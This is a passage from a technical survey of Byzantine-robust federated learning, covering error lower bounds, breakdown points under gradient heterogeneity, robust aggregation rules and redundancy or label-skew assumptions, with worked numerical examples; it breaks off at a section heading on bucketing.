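3. Any output is at least 1 away from one of these optima, so the squared honest gradient is at least 1 in that scenario.

For general n and f, this arrangement gives a squared gradient of at least f/(n − 2f) · G², four times the bound from the first pair of scenarios. The argument also holds for servers that randomize. For any output θ, the average of (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² is θ² + 1, so the expected squared error is at least 1 in at least one scenario.

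### The same limit without a server

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) studies clients that train together without a trusted server, and proves that this problem is equivalent to a simpler one called averaging agreement. Each client starts with a vector, and the honest clients must end with almost equal vectors. The average of their final vectors may differ from the average of their starting vectors by at most C times the largest distance between two honest starting vectors.

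An algorithm for learning can be turned into one for agreeing on an average, and vice versa, with almost the same C. Clients can learn by running the agreement procedure in every round on their gradients, and also on their models to keep them close together. To agree on an average, they can run the learning algorithm with ‖θ − xᵢ‖² as each client's loss, where xᵢ is the client's starting vector. Any limit on how small C can be for agreement therefore applies to learning too, almost unchanged.

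If all messages arrive on time, C cannot be smaller than f/(n − f). The first ten-client example shows why. Eight clients report 0, and they may be the eight honest ones. The honest vectors would then be identical, so the definition permits no error and the algorithm must output 0. But if scenario A is true, 0 differs from the honest average by 1, while the largest distance between honest vectors is 4. C is therefore at least ¼, which equals f/(n − f) for n = 10 and f = 2.

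The limit doubles to 2f/(n − f) if messages can arrive arbitrarily late and each client waits for n − f of them. A client cannot tell a slow sender from a silent attacker, so it may count f Byzantine messages and miss f honest ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also give an algorithm that repeatedly averages the most tightly clustered vectors. Its C comes within a factor of 3/2 of this limit when the system is large and nearly all clients are honest.

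Their theorem measures heterogeneity by K, the largest distance between two honest gradients, so its bound looks different from those with G². When messages arrive on time, the squared gradient is at least (f/(n − f))²K², where the Byzantine share is squared. In the ten-client example, this bound is (2/8)² · 16 = 1, the same as f/(n − 2f) · G² = ⅓ · 3 = 1. If only a few honest clients are far from the rest, K² is much larger than G², which makes up for the smaller factor.

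### Mean estimation and algorithms that reach the bound

If each client's loss is ½‖θ − xᵢ‖², minimizing the honest loss means finding the average of the honest clients' vectors xᵢ. Learning is then the same problem as robust mean estimation, which is estimating an average when some of the points are arbitrary. The usual statistical version assumes that the good points are random draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution's mean, whereas the target in federated learning is the average of the honest clients' own vectors.

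The limit on robustness coefficients, κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), is the version of the bound for a single aggregation step. As in the five-client example behind that limit, a rule with a finite κ must output 0 in the first ten-client example. It cannot output the compromise of 0.5, so its squared error in scenario A is 1.

After long training, the trimmed mean's error is of the same order as the lower bound, as long as the Byzantine share stays well below one half. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove that its robustness coefficient is, up to a numerical constant, f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). For one Byzantine client among 100, this expression is 0.0103 and the lower limit on the coefficient is 0.0102. The coefficients of Krum and the two medians stay of order 1 however small the Byzantine share is.

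*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, describes a different method. Each client sends its entire loss function, and the server computes the optimum for every group of n − f clients. It then checks how far each optimum can move when f members are removed, and outputs the one that moves least. This output is within 2ε of the honest optimum if the clients' losses satisfy the redundancy condition with that ε. But the number of groups grows from 45 for ten clients with two attackers to about 5 × 10²⁰ for 100 clients with 20 attackers, and the paper calls the method impractical.

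### What the bound covers

The bound is a worst case over all problems with a given G, and some of these problems are easier. Suppose four of the eight honest clients have c = √3 and the other four have c = −√3. Their optimum is 0 and G² is 3, as in scenario A. But removing two clients moves the optimum by at most 0.58 instead of 1, so the redundancy argument gives a squared gradient of only ⅓. For a fixed G, that argument gives the largest error when f honest clients share one optimum and all the others share another. An unusual minority is hardest to protect when it is no larger than the number of attackers the server must tolerate.

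G can also predict the error poorly. Allouah and colleagues trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three Byzantine clients. The server averaged similar gradients and then applied the trimmed mean. Training succeeded under all four attacks they tried, although least-squares regression need not satisfy G-gradient dissimilarity for any finite G. They also point out that even a finite G² can be so large that an error bound proportional to it is uninformative. Other assumptions about the honest losses can remove the unavoidable error.

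The theorems also concern the average honest loss, which can hide large differences between clients. At the honest optimum of scenario A, clients 1 and 2 each have a loss of 4.5 and the other six honest clients each have 0.5, for an average of 1.5. At θ = 0, the average is only 0.5 higher, at 2, but the loss has risen to 8 for clients 1 and 2 and fallen to 0 for the other six. There is also no fixed conversion from loss to accuracy, because a classifier's loss can change without changing any of its predictions.

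An attacker can't always cause the error in the theorem. The proof uses whichever scenario is worse for the algorithm, but a real attacker can't change the honest clients' data. In scenario B, the median returns the exact honest optimum whatever the two attackers send. In scenario A, it returns 0 whatever they send, so its error of 1 comes from the rule, not the attack.

The trimmed mean does respond to the attack in scenario A, and the attackers do more damage by behaving like ordinary clients than by sending extreme values. If clients 9 and 10 act as if c = 100, the server discards their values along with two of the zeros, and the result is 8/6, which is 0.33 away from the honest optimum. If they act as if c = 0, the server discards both 4s, and the result is 1 away from the optimum.

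## What share of malicious clients can be tolerated?

If the spread of honest gradients never exceeds a fixed G², an algorithm can in principle tolerate any share of attackers below one half. Many ordinary learning problems violate that condition, and for some of them the limit is much lower.

The two-client regression example of Allouah and colleagues is one such problem, because the spread of its gradients is θ²/4. If θ stays between −10 and 10 during training, G² = 25 is a valid bound, but if θ may reach 100, G² must be 2,500. An error guarantee proportional to G² therefore gets worse as the allowed range of θ grows. Yet θ = 0 minimizes both clients' losses, since the second client's loss is the same for every θ, so (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity holds with G = 0.

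The second client is indifferent because its only data point has input 0. Similarly, a hospital that treats no children has no evidence about the coefficient for a childhood disease. Indifferent clients do no harm when everyone is honest, but they make attackers more powerful.

### One attacker among three clients

Suppose one of three clients is Byzantine and the server can't tell which. Client 1 behaves as if its loss were ½(θ − z)², client 2 as if its loss were constant, and client 3 as if its loss were ½θ². The honest optimum is z if clients 1 and 2 are honest, and 0 if clients 2 and 3 are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its output is at least |z|/2 from one of the two optima. Since z can be any number, this error can be arbitrarily large.

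The honest clients satisfy the heterogeneity condition with G = 0 and B = 1 in both cases. Client 2 has gradient 0 and the other honest client has gradient g, so the average is g/2 and the spread is g²/4, which equals the squared average. Only a third of the clients are Byzantine, but client 2's zero gradient in effect leaves one honest client against one attacker.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose f honest clients have gradient g and the other n − 2f are indifferent, with gradient zero. The average honest gradient is then fg/(n − f), and the spread is f(n − 2f)g²/(n − f)². Dividing the spread by the squared average gives B² = (n − 2f)/f, or f/n = 1/(2 + B²). At this value of B², all but f of the honest clients may be indifferent, and the f attackers can match those remaining f in number.

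### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If G > 0 and the honest loss is μ-strongly convex, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on every problem with a given G and B only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below this share, there are problems on which the honest loss ends above its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

For neural networks, where the aim is a small gradient, the corresponding bound on the squared honest gradient is ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G². Setting B = 0 gives the earlier bound and the limit of one half on the share of malicious clients.

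For 20 clients, the theorem implies the following limits:

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers among 20 clients | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | no finite bound |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | no finite bound |

The error rises steeply near the limit. With 4 attackers, the factor in the last column is 1 when B² = 2 and 10 when B² = 2.9.

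### How the proof works

Like the proof for B = 0, this proof compares two scenarios that look identical to the server, but here the clients' losses have different curvatures as well as different minima. The first f clients have loss (α/2)(θ − z)², the middle n − 2f have θ²/(2K), and the last f have (α/2)θ². When K is large, the middle clients' losses are almost flat.

With 20 clients, 4 attackers, B² = 2, G² = 9 and μ = 1, the construction gives α = 3, K = 3 and z = 4:

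| Clients | Loss | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | (3/2)(θ − 4)² | honest | Byzantine |
| 5–16 | θ²/6 | honest | honest |
| 17–20 | (3/2)θ² | Byzantine | honest |

In scenario A, four honest clients have gradient 3(θ − 4) and twelve have θ/3. Their average is θ − 3, so the honest optimum is 3. Three quarters of the honest clients have their own optimum at 0, but the honest optimum is closer to 4 because the other four clients' losses have nine times the curvature. In scenario B, the honest optimum is 0.

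The clients in both scenarios are no more heterogeneous than the theorem allows. In scenario A, the spread of the honest gradients is (4/3)θ² − 12θ + 27. The condition allows 9 + 2(θ − 3)², or 2θ² − 12θ + 27, which is at least as large for every θ. In scenario B, the spread is (4/3)θ², which is also within the limit.

Any output is at least 1.5 away from one of the two minimizers, 0 and 3. The honest loss has curvature 1 in both scenarios, so in at least one of them the loss at the output is at least ½ · 1.5² = 1.125 above its minimum, which is the value in the theorem. For B = 0 and the same G², the bound would be 0.375.

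The bound becomes infinite at the breakdown point because the distance between the two optima grows without limit as the middle clients' curvature falls to zero. With μ = 1, the proof sets this curvature to 1 − fB²/(n − 2f), which is ⅓ here and approaches zero as f/n approaches 1/(2 + B²).

At the breakdown point itself, K can be arbitrarily large. The distance z is limited for a given K, because the middle clients still pull weakly toward 0 and this disagreement counts toward G². A larger K weakens the pull, so Allouah and colleagues let z² grow in proportion to K. For the three clients above, with G = 1 and a middle client of curvature 1/K, the condition allows z up to 2√K, which is 20 for K = 100 and 200 for K = 10,000. The output misses one of the optima by about half that distance.

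### What gradient descent can guarantee

Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the basic training loop with a robust aggregation rule. By the definition of the robustness coefficient, the squared error of the server's aggregate is at most κ times the spread of the honest gradients, which is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖², where g is the honest average gradient at the current model. With a suitable learning rate, a step lowers the honest loss whenever this squared error is below ‖g‖².

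If κB² < 1, training makes progress as long as ‖g‖² is larger than κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² ≥ 1, the permitted error is at least as large as the gradient at every model, so the analysis never guarantees progress.

For strongly convex honest losses (and some others), the final result is that after T rounds the honest loss exceeds its minimum by at most

κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + exp(−(μ/M)(1 − κB²)T) · D,

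where M bounds the curvature of the honest loss and D is the initial excess. The second term vanishes with more training, but the first does not.

For a rule with the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 is equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the guarantee would hold up to the breakdown point. The remaining error would be (1/2μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², which is four times the lower bound in the theorem.

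A small change to the scenarios removes that factor of four. Suppose clients 17–20 report (3/2)(θ + 4)² instead. The two possible optima are then 3 and −3, and by symmetry both honest groups satisfy the condition. Any output is at least 3 away from one optimum, so the excess loss is at least 4.5. The upper bound is also 4.5 for κ = 4/12 = ⅓, so a rule with the smallest possible coefficient would have exactly the best possible worst-case error.

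### The gap left by existing rules

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with this coefficient. Nearest-neighbor mixing brings several rules within a constant factor of it, which gives the right order of error when the share of attackers is well below the limit. But a larger constant lowers the breakdown point. If κ is c times the minimum, the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + cB²).

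Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, narrow the gap with a version of centered clipping that needs no preset clipping length. In each iteration, the server measures each vector's distance from its current guess and clips any larger distance to the 2f-th largest. They prove a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f), the smallest they know of. This is about twice the minimum when attackers are rare and three times the minimum when 4 of 20 clients are attackers. The guarantee no longer holds once a third of the clients are Byzantine.

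For comparison, they list a coefficient for the trimmed mean of x(1 + x), where x = 6f/(n − 2f). Putting both coefficients into the condition κB² < 1 gives the share of attackers below which gradient descent has a guarantee:

| B² | Limit for any algorithm | Clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 5.4% |
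| 8 | 10% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

With B² = 2 and 20 clients, no algorithm can guarantee anything against five attackers. The clipping rule is guaranteed to tolerate two attackers, and the trimmed mean one. Both rules may tolerate more, because the listed coefficients are upper bounds on the true ones.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that a better analysis alone can't close the gap if κ is the only thing known about the rule. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, they construct a problem and a rule with coefficient κ for which training ends with a squared gradient of order κG²/(1 − κB²). The rule makes a controlled error in every round, and these errors steadily push training toward the wrong optimum. Shi, Peng and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for B = 0.

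Ruan and colleagues also simulated a one-parameter problem with a rule whose squared error was always exactly κ times the spread. The final error grew with B², and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² for which training worked at all. However, both the proof and the simulation use an artificial rule whose error is as large as its coefficient permits. The trimmed mean may do better than its coefficient suggests, and a rule with a smaller coefficient may exist, so the gap between the breakdown point and what existing rules guarantee remains open.

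### Do attackers also slow training down?

The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the exponent of the upper bound, so the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κB²). For κ = ⅓, B² = 1 requires 1.5 times as many rounds as B² = 0, B² = 2 requires 3 times as many, and B² = 2.9 requires 30 times as many.

Attackers could cause this by shortening the aggregate without reversing it. If κ = ⅓, B² = 2, and the model is far enough from the optimum that G² is negligible, the error can be 82% as long as the honest gradient. The server may then receive a vector that points in the right direction but has only 18% of the proper length. Allouah and colleagues observed slower training in their regression experiment with three attackers among ten clients, but they left open whether every robust algorithm must slow down.

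Later work has not settled this. The upper bounds of Ruan and colleagues contain the same factor, and their lower bounds concern only the final error. Gaucher and colleagues give an accelerated method that reaches an error of the optimal order despite attackers. It needs only about √(M/μ) rounds, while ordinary gradient descent needs a number proportional to M/μ. But the accelerated method's guarantee requires κB² to be below roughly 1/√(M/μ), so it covers only cases with little slowdown to begin with. For M/μ = 100, the limit on κB² is about 0.1, where the slowdown factor is above 0.9.

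Their second method helps when the server has a substitute for the honest loss, such as the loss on a small dataset of its own or the loss of one trusted client. The server does more computation between rounds, and the number of rounds depends on how much the substitute's curvature differs from the honest loss's. In their experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, the new methods were much faster than plain gradient descent. The second method withstood about as many attackers as plain gradient descent, while the accelerated methods withstood fewer.

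### A breakdown at one quarter on MNIST

Allouah and colleagues tested whether robust training fails before attackers make up half of the clients. They trained a logistic regression for 500 steps on a tenth of MNIST, with ten honest clients that each held images of a single digit. They added between one and nine attackers that flipped the signs of their gradients. The server applied nearest-neighbor mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

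All four combinations consistently failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter. Three attackers among 13 clients make up 23% and four among 14 make up 29%, so the failures began with the fourth attacker. If the theorem's limit were the cause, B² would have to be between 1.5 and 2.3.

The experiment does not test that explanation, because it includes no independent measurement of B. It also used only one attack and the same mixing step in every case. A stronger attack might break these rules with fewer than four attackers, and a different algorithm might tolerate more. Under the theorem, some problem with the given G and B defeats every algorithm above the limit, but this dataset need not be such a problem. The experiment does show that four standard rules, even with mixing, can fail when well under half of the clients are malicious.

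### How large are G and B?

Finding the true values of G and B would require checking every possible model. For the MNIST problem, Allouah and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. They trained a model without attackers and chose a second, very distant model with every parameter equal to 10,000.
2. At 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two, they measured the spread of the honest gradients and the squared average gradient.
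3. The largest spread served as the uniform bound G² for the case B = 0.
4. For the weaker condition, they tried 100 values of B², computed the smallest G² that satisfied the condition at all 101 points, and kept the pair with the smallest error bound.

The uniform bound gave an extremely large error compared with the weaker condition. This supports including B, though the comparison depends partly on choosing a model so distant that training might never approach it. The estimates can also be too low, because they cover only one line through a space with hundreds of dimensions.

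They also cannot predict where training breaks down. For each number of attackers f, the search covered values of B² only up to (n − 2f)/f, where the theorem's guarantee ends. With four attackers, for example, it stopped at 1.5. The search would therefore have found a B² within the permitted range however many attackers there were.

Allouah and colleagues compared predicted with actual errors on a different problem, a least-squares regression with 20 honest clients that held one data point each. They could calculate the curvatures exactly for this problem, and they estimated κ as the largest ratio of squared error to honest spread observed during training under four attacks. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and measured errors rose similarly as attackers were added. But once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training,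 which made it too large to be useful. They believe the constants in the proof are too large. The prediction is also not a strict guarantee, since an attack they didn't try could produce a larger κ.

Theory can instead provide a safe value of B, but that value may be very pessimistic. If L_max, the largest client curvature, is 100 times μ, the formula B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 gives B² = 199 and a breakdown point of 1/201, or about 0.5%. Gaucher and colleagues derive an alternative for convex losses, B² = 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between any two honest clients. If Δ is half of μ, then B² = 0.5 and the breakdown point is 40%, even if L_max is 100 times μ. The best models for different clients can therefore differ widely without lowering the breakdown point, as long as the clients' losses have similar curvature.

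*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* examines a case where this holds. It assumes every honest client's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale, so all the losses have the same curvature except for sampling error. The equivalent of B² then comes only from sampling error. With enough fresh samples per round, κB² < 1 holds for any fixed κ, so this requirement no longer limits the share of attackers beyond f < n/2. Differences between the clients' true coefficients still leave an error proportional to κ.

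This result does not contradict the breakdown point, because the result assumes there are no indifferent clients, and the proof of the breakdown point depends on them. It also doesn't help a server whose clients are indifferent to some parameters. A client that knows the covariance of its inputs can rescale them to meet the assumption. But clients with different covariances would need different rescalings, and the same coefficients would then describe a different model for each client. If a client's input is always zero, neither rescaling nor collecting more samples of the same kind would meet the assumption.

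## When can the error be driven to zero?

The lower bound depends on honest clients having different best models. If one model is best for all of them, G is zero and an exact answer may be possible. This can happen when the model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data, or when the clients' data are redundant. Other work assumes instead that clients differ only in how common each label is, that attackers can change only their own labels, or that clients draw fresh data in every round. These assumptions help, but none removes the error while honest clients still need different models. A server can also give each client its own model, but then the goal is no longer to learn a single shared model.

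### A model that fits every honest client

An overparameterized model has enough parameters to fit all of its training data. If one client holds only images of 2s and another only images of 7s, a large neural network can classify both sets correctly. Both clients' gradients are then close to zero at the same θ, even though the clients have no digit in common.

When G = 0, a robust rule's squared error is at most κB²‖g‖², where g is the average gradient of the honest clients. If κB² < 1, attackers can therefore do less damage as ‖g‖ shrinks.

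This argument works only if the rule's error shrinks with the spread. Centered clipping with a fixed length τ fails this condition, because five attackers among 25 clients can shift the result by τ/5 even if every honest gradient is zero and the server starts from v = 0. The version by Gaucher and colleagues meets it because it sets the clipping length from the vectors the server receives.

In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error vanishes under this kind of rule. Let δ = f/n, and let c be the constant of the rule, whose expected squared error is at most cδ times the squared distance between pairs of honest vectors. If G = 0 and B² < 1/(60cδ), the squared honest gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

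1/(1 − 60cδB²) · (σ√(MD(cδ + 1/n)/T) + MD/T),

where M again bounds the curvature of the honest loss and D is its initial excess. Both terms go to zero as T grows, even if clients estimate their gradients from small batches.

For c = 1 and δ = 0.1, B² must be below 1/6, so the typical distance of an honest gradient from the average may be at most 41% of the average's length. This is demanding. Ten honest clients with mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length have B² = 9.

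The constants the paper proves for real rules are also much larger than 1. With bucketing, its formulas give at least 16 for the geometric median and about 85 for Krum. If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, these values limit B² to about 0.01 and 0.002, respectively. The limits are probably this small because the proof is loose, since the breakdown point for any algorithm at this share of attackers is B² = 8.

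At B² = 8, having a model that fits every honest client no longer guarantees that the error can be driven to zero. With one attacker among ten clients, eight of the nine honest clients may have losses that don't depend on θ, as in the earlier three-client example, and the server can't distinguish the ninth from the attacker.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that one can always meet the condition on B² by choosing a smaller B² and a larger G², as long as θ stays within a limited range. But a positive G brings back a permanent error of order cδG². In the two-client regression with spread θ²/4, G = 0 and B² = 1 are enough. If B² can be at most 0.1 and θ ranges from −10 to 10, G² must be at least 22.5.

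They also tested the idea by widening the layers of their MNIST network, with data sorted by digit and 3 attackers among 20 clients. Wider networks had a lower training loss despite the attackers, and a lower measured B². This supports the predicted trend but does not establish the theorem's condition, which requires B² to stay below a specific number at every possible model, including those not reached during training.

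Karimireddy and colleagues say that sufficient overparameterization, which gives G = 0, is typical of realistic settings. G = 0 is plausible for large networks if clients merely hold different kinds of images. It fails if two hospitals label the same scan differently, because no single model can match both labels. Fitting the clients' training data does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

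A server could train on a few clients it trusts and check whether one model brings all of their losses close to zero. If one does, that is evidence that G = 0 among those clients, but it does not show that B is small or that the remaining clients are similar.

### Redundant data

As stated in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), Gupta and Vaidya's 2f-redundancy requires any group of at least n − 2f honest clients to have the same best models as all honest clients together. This ensures that the server never has to rely on a single informative client.

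A small regression shows why this makes exact recovery possible. Four clients, one of them Byzantine, each report one data point, and the server fits a line to the points. The honest points are (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 5), which all lie on y = 1 + 2x. The Byzantine client reports (3, 0).

1. The server looks for a line that passes through at least three of the four points.
2. Any three points include at least two honest ones.
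3. Two honest points determine the line, because their x values differ. Any line the server finds must therefore be y = 1 + 2x.

The attacker cannot change the result, even if it sees the honest points before choosing its own. A point on the correct line does no harm, and the server ignores any point off the line.

Now suppose the honest points are (1, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 5). They still fit y = 1 + 2x exactly, so G is still zero. But two of the honest clients have the same point, and many lines pass through it. If the attacker reports (0, 7), the line y = 7 − 4x also passes through three of the four points, and the server cannot tell which line is correct. The data violate 2f-redundancy because n − 2f = 2 honest clients are not always enough to determine the answer.

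Redundancy implies that the honest gradients all vanish at the shared optimum, as long as the losses are differentiable and f is at least 1. The gradients in any set of n − 2f honest clients sum to zero at the optimum, so if two such sets differ in one member, the two clients that were exchanged must have the same gradient there. This holds for every pair of honest clients, so all honest gradients are equal at the optimum, and since they sum to zero, each of them is zero. Redundancy is therefore a stronger assumption than a common optimum for all honest clients.

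The exact condition fails when the data are noisy. If the third honest point in the first example is (2, 5.6), the best line for the three honest clients is y = 0.9 + 2.3x. Without the first client, it becomes y = 0.4 + 2.6x, so the pair of coefficients moves by about 0.58. This is why *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* relaxes the condition to (2f, ε)-redundancy, where ε is the tolerance described earlier.

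*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) argues that the condition arises naturally in many applications. It holds trivially if all clients' data come from the same distribution, and it also holds for different distributions if every group of n − 2f honest clients has enough information to solve the whole problem. These claims are most convincing for expected losses, because with finite, noisy datasets even clients from the same population usually have slightly different optima.

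Engineers can sometimes create redundancy, for example by giving several machines copies of the same data. A federated server can't do this, because the data stay with the clients. It also can't easily test for redundancy. In the example with duplicate points, the presence of two possible lines shows that something is wrong, but attackers could also imitate a consistent group of honest clients when the real ones are not redundant.

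Like the earlier method that compares groups of clients, the line-fitting procedure is impractical for large systems. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* gives an algorithm for clients that train without a server and proves that the algorithm finds the exact optimum. The proof assumes redundancy, a positive "fault-tolerance margin", and several conditions on the losses. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) relates the optimization problem to finding a point that lies in every honest client's set. In the regression, each client's set contains all lines through its point, and the correct line is the one that lies in every honest client's set.

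### Clients that differ only in their label proportions

*BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) assumes a kind of heterogeneity called label skew. For example, every client's images of a 7 come from the same distribution, but some clients have many 7s and others have none. A client's expected gradient is then exactly the weighted average of class gradients described earlier.

With two classes, all expected honest gradients lie on the line segment between the two class gradients. With three classes they lie in a triangle, and with ten in a nine-dimensional set, even if the model has millions of parameters. Bao and He confirmed on MNIST that nearly all the variation in honest gradients falls in nine dimensions.

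BOBA uses this structure in two stages:

1. The server fits a subspace of the right dimension to the clients' gradients. It keeps the n − f gradients closest to its current subspace, refits the subspace to them, and repeats. It then projects every gradient onto the result, which removes any component that label skew could not have produced.
2. The server computes a gradient for each class from a few labeled examples of its own. It uses these to calculate what label proportions would explain each client's gradient, rejects clients with strongly negative proportions, and averages the rest.

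Suppose two classes have gradients at 0 and 10 along the fitted line. An honest gradient at 7 corresponds to 30% of the first class and 70% of the second. The server rejects a vector at 16, which would need proportions of −60% and 160%, but accepts one at 14, which would need −40% and 140%, because Bao and He set the cutoff at −50%. They need some tolerance because the estimates are noisy and many honest clients have no data from some classes.

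With ten classes, this cutoff is permissive. A client could send a vector that corresponds to 550% of one class and −50% of each of the other nine, and still pass. This is why the error bound that Bao and He prove grows with the cutoff.

The trusted data are few but essential. The server had 20 examples per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 30 per class for AG-News, a set of news articles. There were 100, 100 and 160 honest clients and 15, 15 and 54 attackers. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the first three rows give each method's worst result over large random vectors, reversed gradients and ALIE:

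| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.8 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| MultiKrum | 89.2 | 54.8 | 77.0 |
| BOBA | 90.5 | 68.2 | 87.9 |
| Server's own data only | 82.4 | 23.4 | 81.2 |
| Plain average, no attackers | 90.7 | 70.2 | 88.3 |

MultiKrum was the best of the other defenses on all three datasets. Bao and He also gave the other defenses access to the server's data by mixing in its gradient, but this did not help. They did not test the mimic attack or an attack designed to exploit BOBA's cutoff.

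Even when sampling noise vanishes, BOBA's error remains proportional to the Byzantine share. Bao and He explain that no method can avoid this, because an attacker can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual label proportions and so change the overall mix of classes. But if one model fits every class perfectly, all the class gradients vanish at that model, and a distorted mix no longer moves the optimum. Overparameterization would therefore help under label skew, although training would still have to reach that model.

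The method also needs enough honest clients to hold each class. Its guarantee requires any n − 2f honest clients to span the full set of class gradients, a condition similar to 2f-redundancy. If each client held a single class, each class would need more than f honest clients. With f = 16 and ten classes, that would take at least 170 honest clients.

Label skew is plausible if users photograph the same kinds of objects in different proportions. It is less plausible for hospitals with different scanners, because images with the same label differ between clients. Bao and He note that the approach extends to other mixtures, where a hidden category such as scanner type replaces the label. The server would then need trusted examples from each category. The server could partly check the label skew assumption by testing whether gradients from clients it trusts lie close to the subspace spanned by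 its own class gradients.

### Attackers who can change only their labels

A weaker attacker can do only limited damage to plain averaging. Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure email system whose users can mark spam as legitimate but can't tamper with the training software. As described earlier, their bound for the average is (f/n)²A², where A is the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average.

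A is provably finite for softmax regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. For a single example with features a, the gradient is never longer than 2‖a‖, whatever label the attacker chooses. A wrong label can therefore reverse the direction of an update without making it arbitrarily large. If features are nonnegative, as pixel values are, A and the largest honest deviation ξ have the same upper bound, which depends on each client's average features. When each class belongs to a single client, ξ is of the same order as this bound.

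When A = ξ and 10% of clients are poisoned, the squared-gradient bounds are, up to constants, 0.01ξ² for the average, 0.016ξ² for the trimmed mean and 0.1ξ² for centered clipping. With 40% poisoned, they are 0.16ξ², 4ξ² and 0.4ξ². The bound for the average stays finite even if most clients are poisoned, but a bound close to A² is not a useful guarantee.

Restricting the attacker does not remove the unavoidable error. For algorithms that cannot identify the honest clients, Peng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (f/n)² · min(A², ξ²). This bound goes to zero only if the honest clients agree or the poisoned gradients match the honest average.

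Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging can beat robust rules when clients' data differ enough. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with one poisoned client among ten, and varied both the Dirichlet parameter, which controls how similar the clients' data are, and the share of labels that the attacker flipped. At a parameter of 0.01, plain averaging was the best of the tested rules at every attack strength, including no flipping. At 0.03, it was the best unless the attacker flipped every label. As the data became more similar, robust rules overtook it.

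These are extreme splits. With a parameter of 1, softmax regression did best with FABA, a robust rule that discards outliers, and LFighter, which clusters gradients and discards the smaller, denser clusters. Measurements of A and ξ fit the theory because ξ was close to A only in the split that gave each client one class.

The assumption is plausible where attackers control data but not software. The server can't confirm it from the updates alone, because a client with modified software can send the same updates as one with flipped labels and later send more harmful ones.

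### Does heterogeneity shrink during training?

A fixed G² represents the spread among honest clients as constant throughout training. In the regression model of *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, part of this spread shrinks, but the part caused by real differences between clients does not.

Suppose two clients have true coefficients 1 and 3, and their inputs have mean square 1. With unlimited data, their gradients are 2(θ − 1) and 2(θ − 3), which are 4 apart at every θ. If each client instead estimates its gradient from a finite batch, the inputs might happen to have mean square 1.1 for the first client and 0.9 for the second. At θ = 100 the gradients are then 217.8 and 174.6, which differ by 43.2. At θ = 2 they are 2.2 and −1.8, which again differ by 4. With larger batches and mean squares of 1.01 and 0.99, the gradients would differ by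 only about 8 at θ = 100.

In the paper's bound on the average spread over T rounds, the effect of the starting point shrinks like 1/T. One term, the average squared distance Γ between the honest clients' true coefficients, remains no matter how long training lasts or how large the batches are.

After long training with very large batches, the bound on the squared honest gradient is of order κΓ. For a fixed κ > 0, it reaches zero only if the honest clients have the same true coefficients. Since the analysis already assumes that their inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, this condition almost amounts to requiring identical data.

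The analysis also requires many fresh samples from each client in every round. The number grows with (R² + 1)², where R bounds the length of an input vector. With d uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, R² is at least d, so for 100 inputs this factor exceeds 10,000, not counting constants and a logarithmic factor. This many samples are enough for the proof, but training may need fewer.

For nonlinear regression, the paper proves a similar result in which the required sample size grows with the number of model parameters. A large neural network would therefore need a very large sample. The result also assumes that all honest clients have the same input distribution, so their data can differ only in how outputs depend on inputs.

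A server could use clients it trusts to estimate how the spread changes, and a client could compare its inputs with the assumed scale and correlations. It is realistic to assume fresh data in every round for sensors that keep recording, but a hospital would normally reuse a fixed set of records. The model then depends on the same samples that are used to compute later gradients, and the paper leaves this case to future work.

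## What do bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing achieve?

When honest clients need different models, a server can't remove the error but can try to keep it close to the lower bound. Krum and the two medians do this badly, because their robustness coefficients stay of order 1 even when attackers are rare. A server can add bucketing or nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) before any of these rules. Both average the clients' vectors with one another, so the rule receives vectors that differ less.

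### How bucketing works

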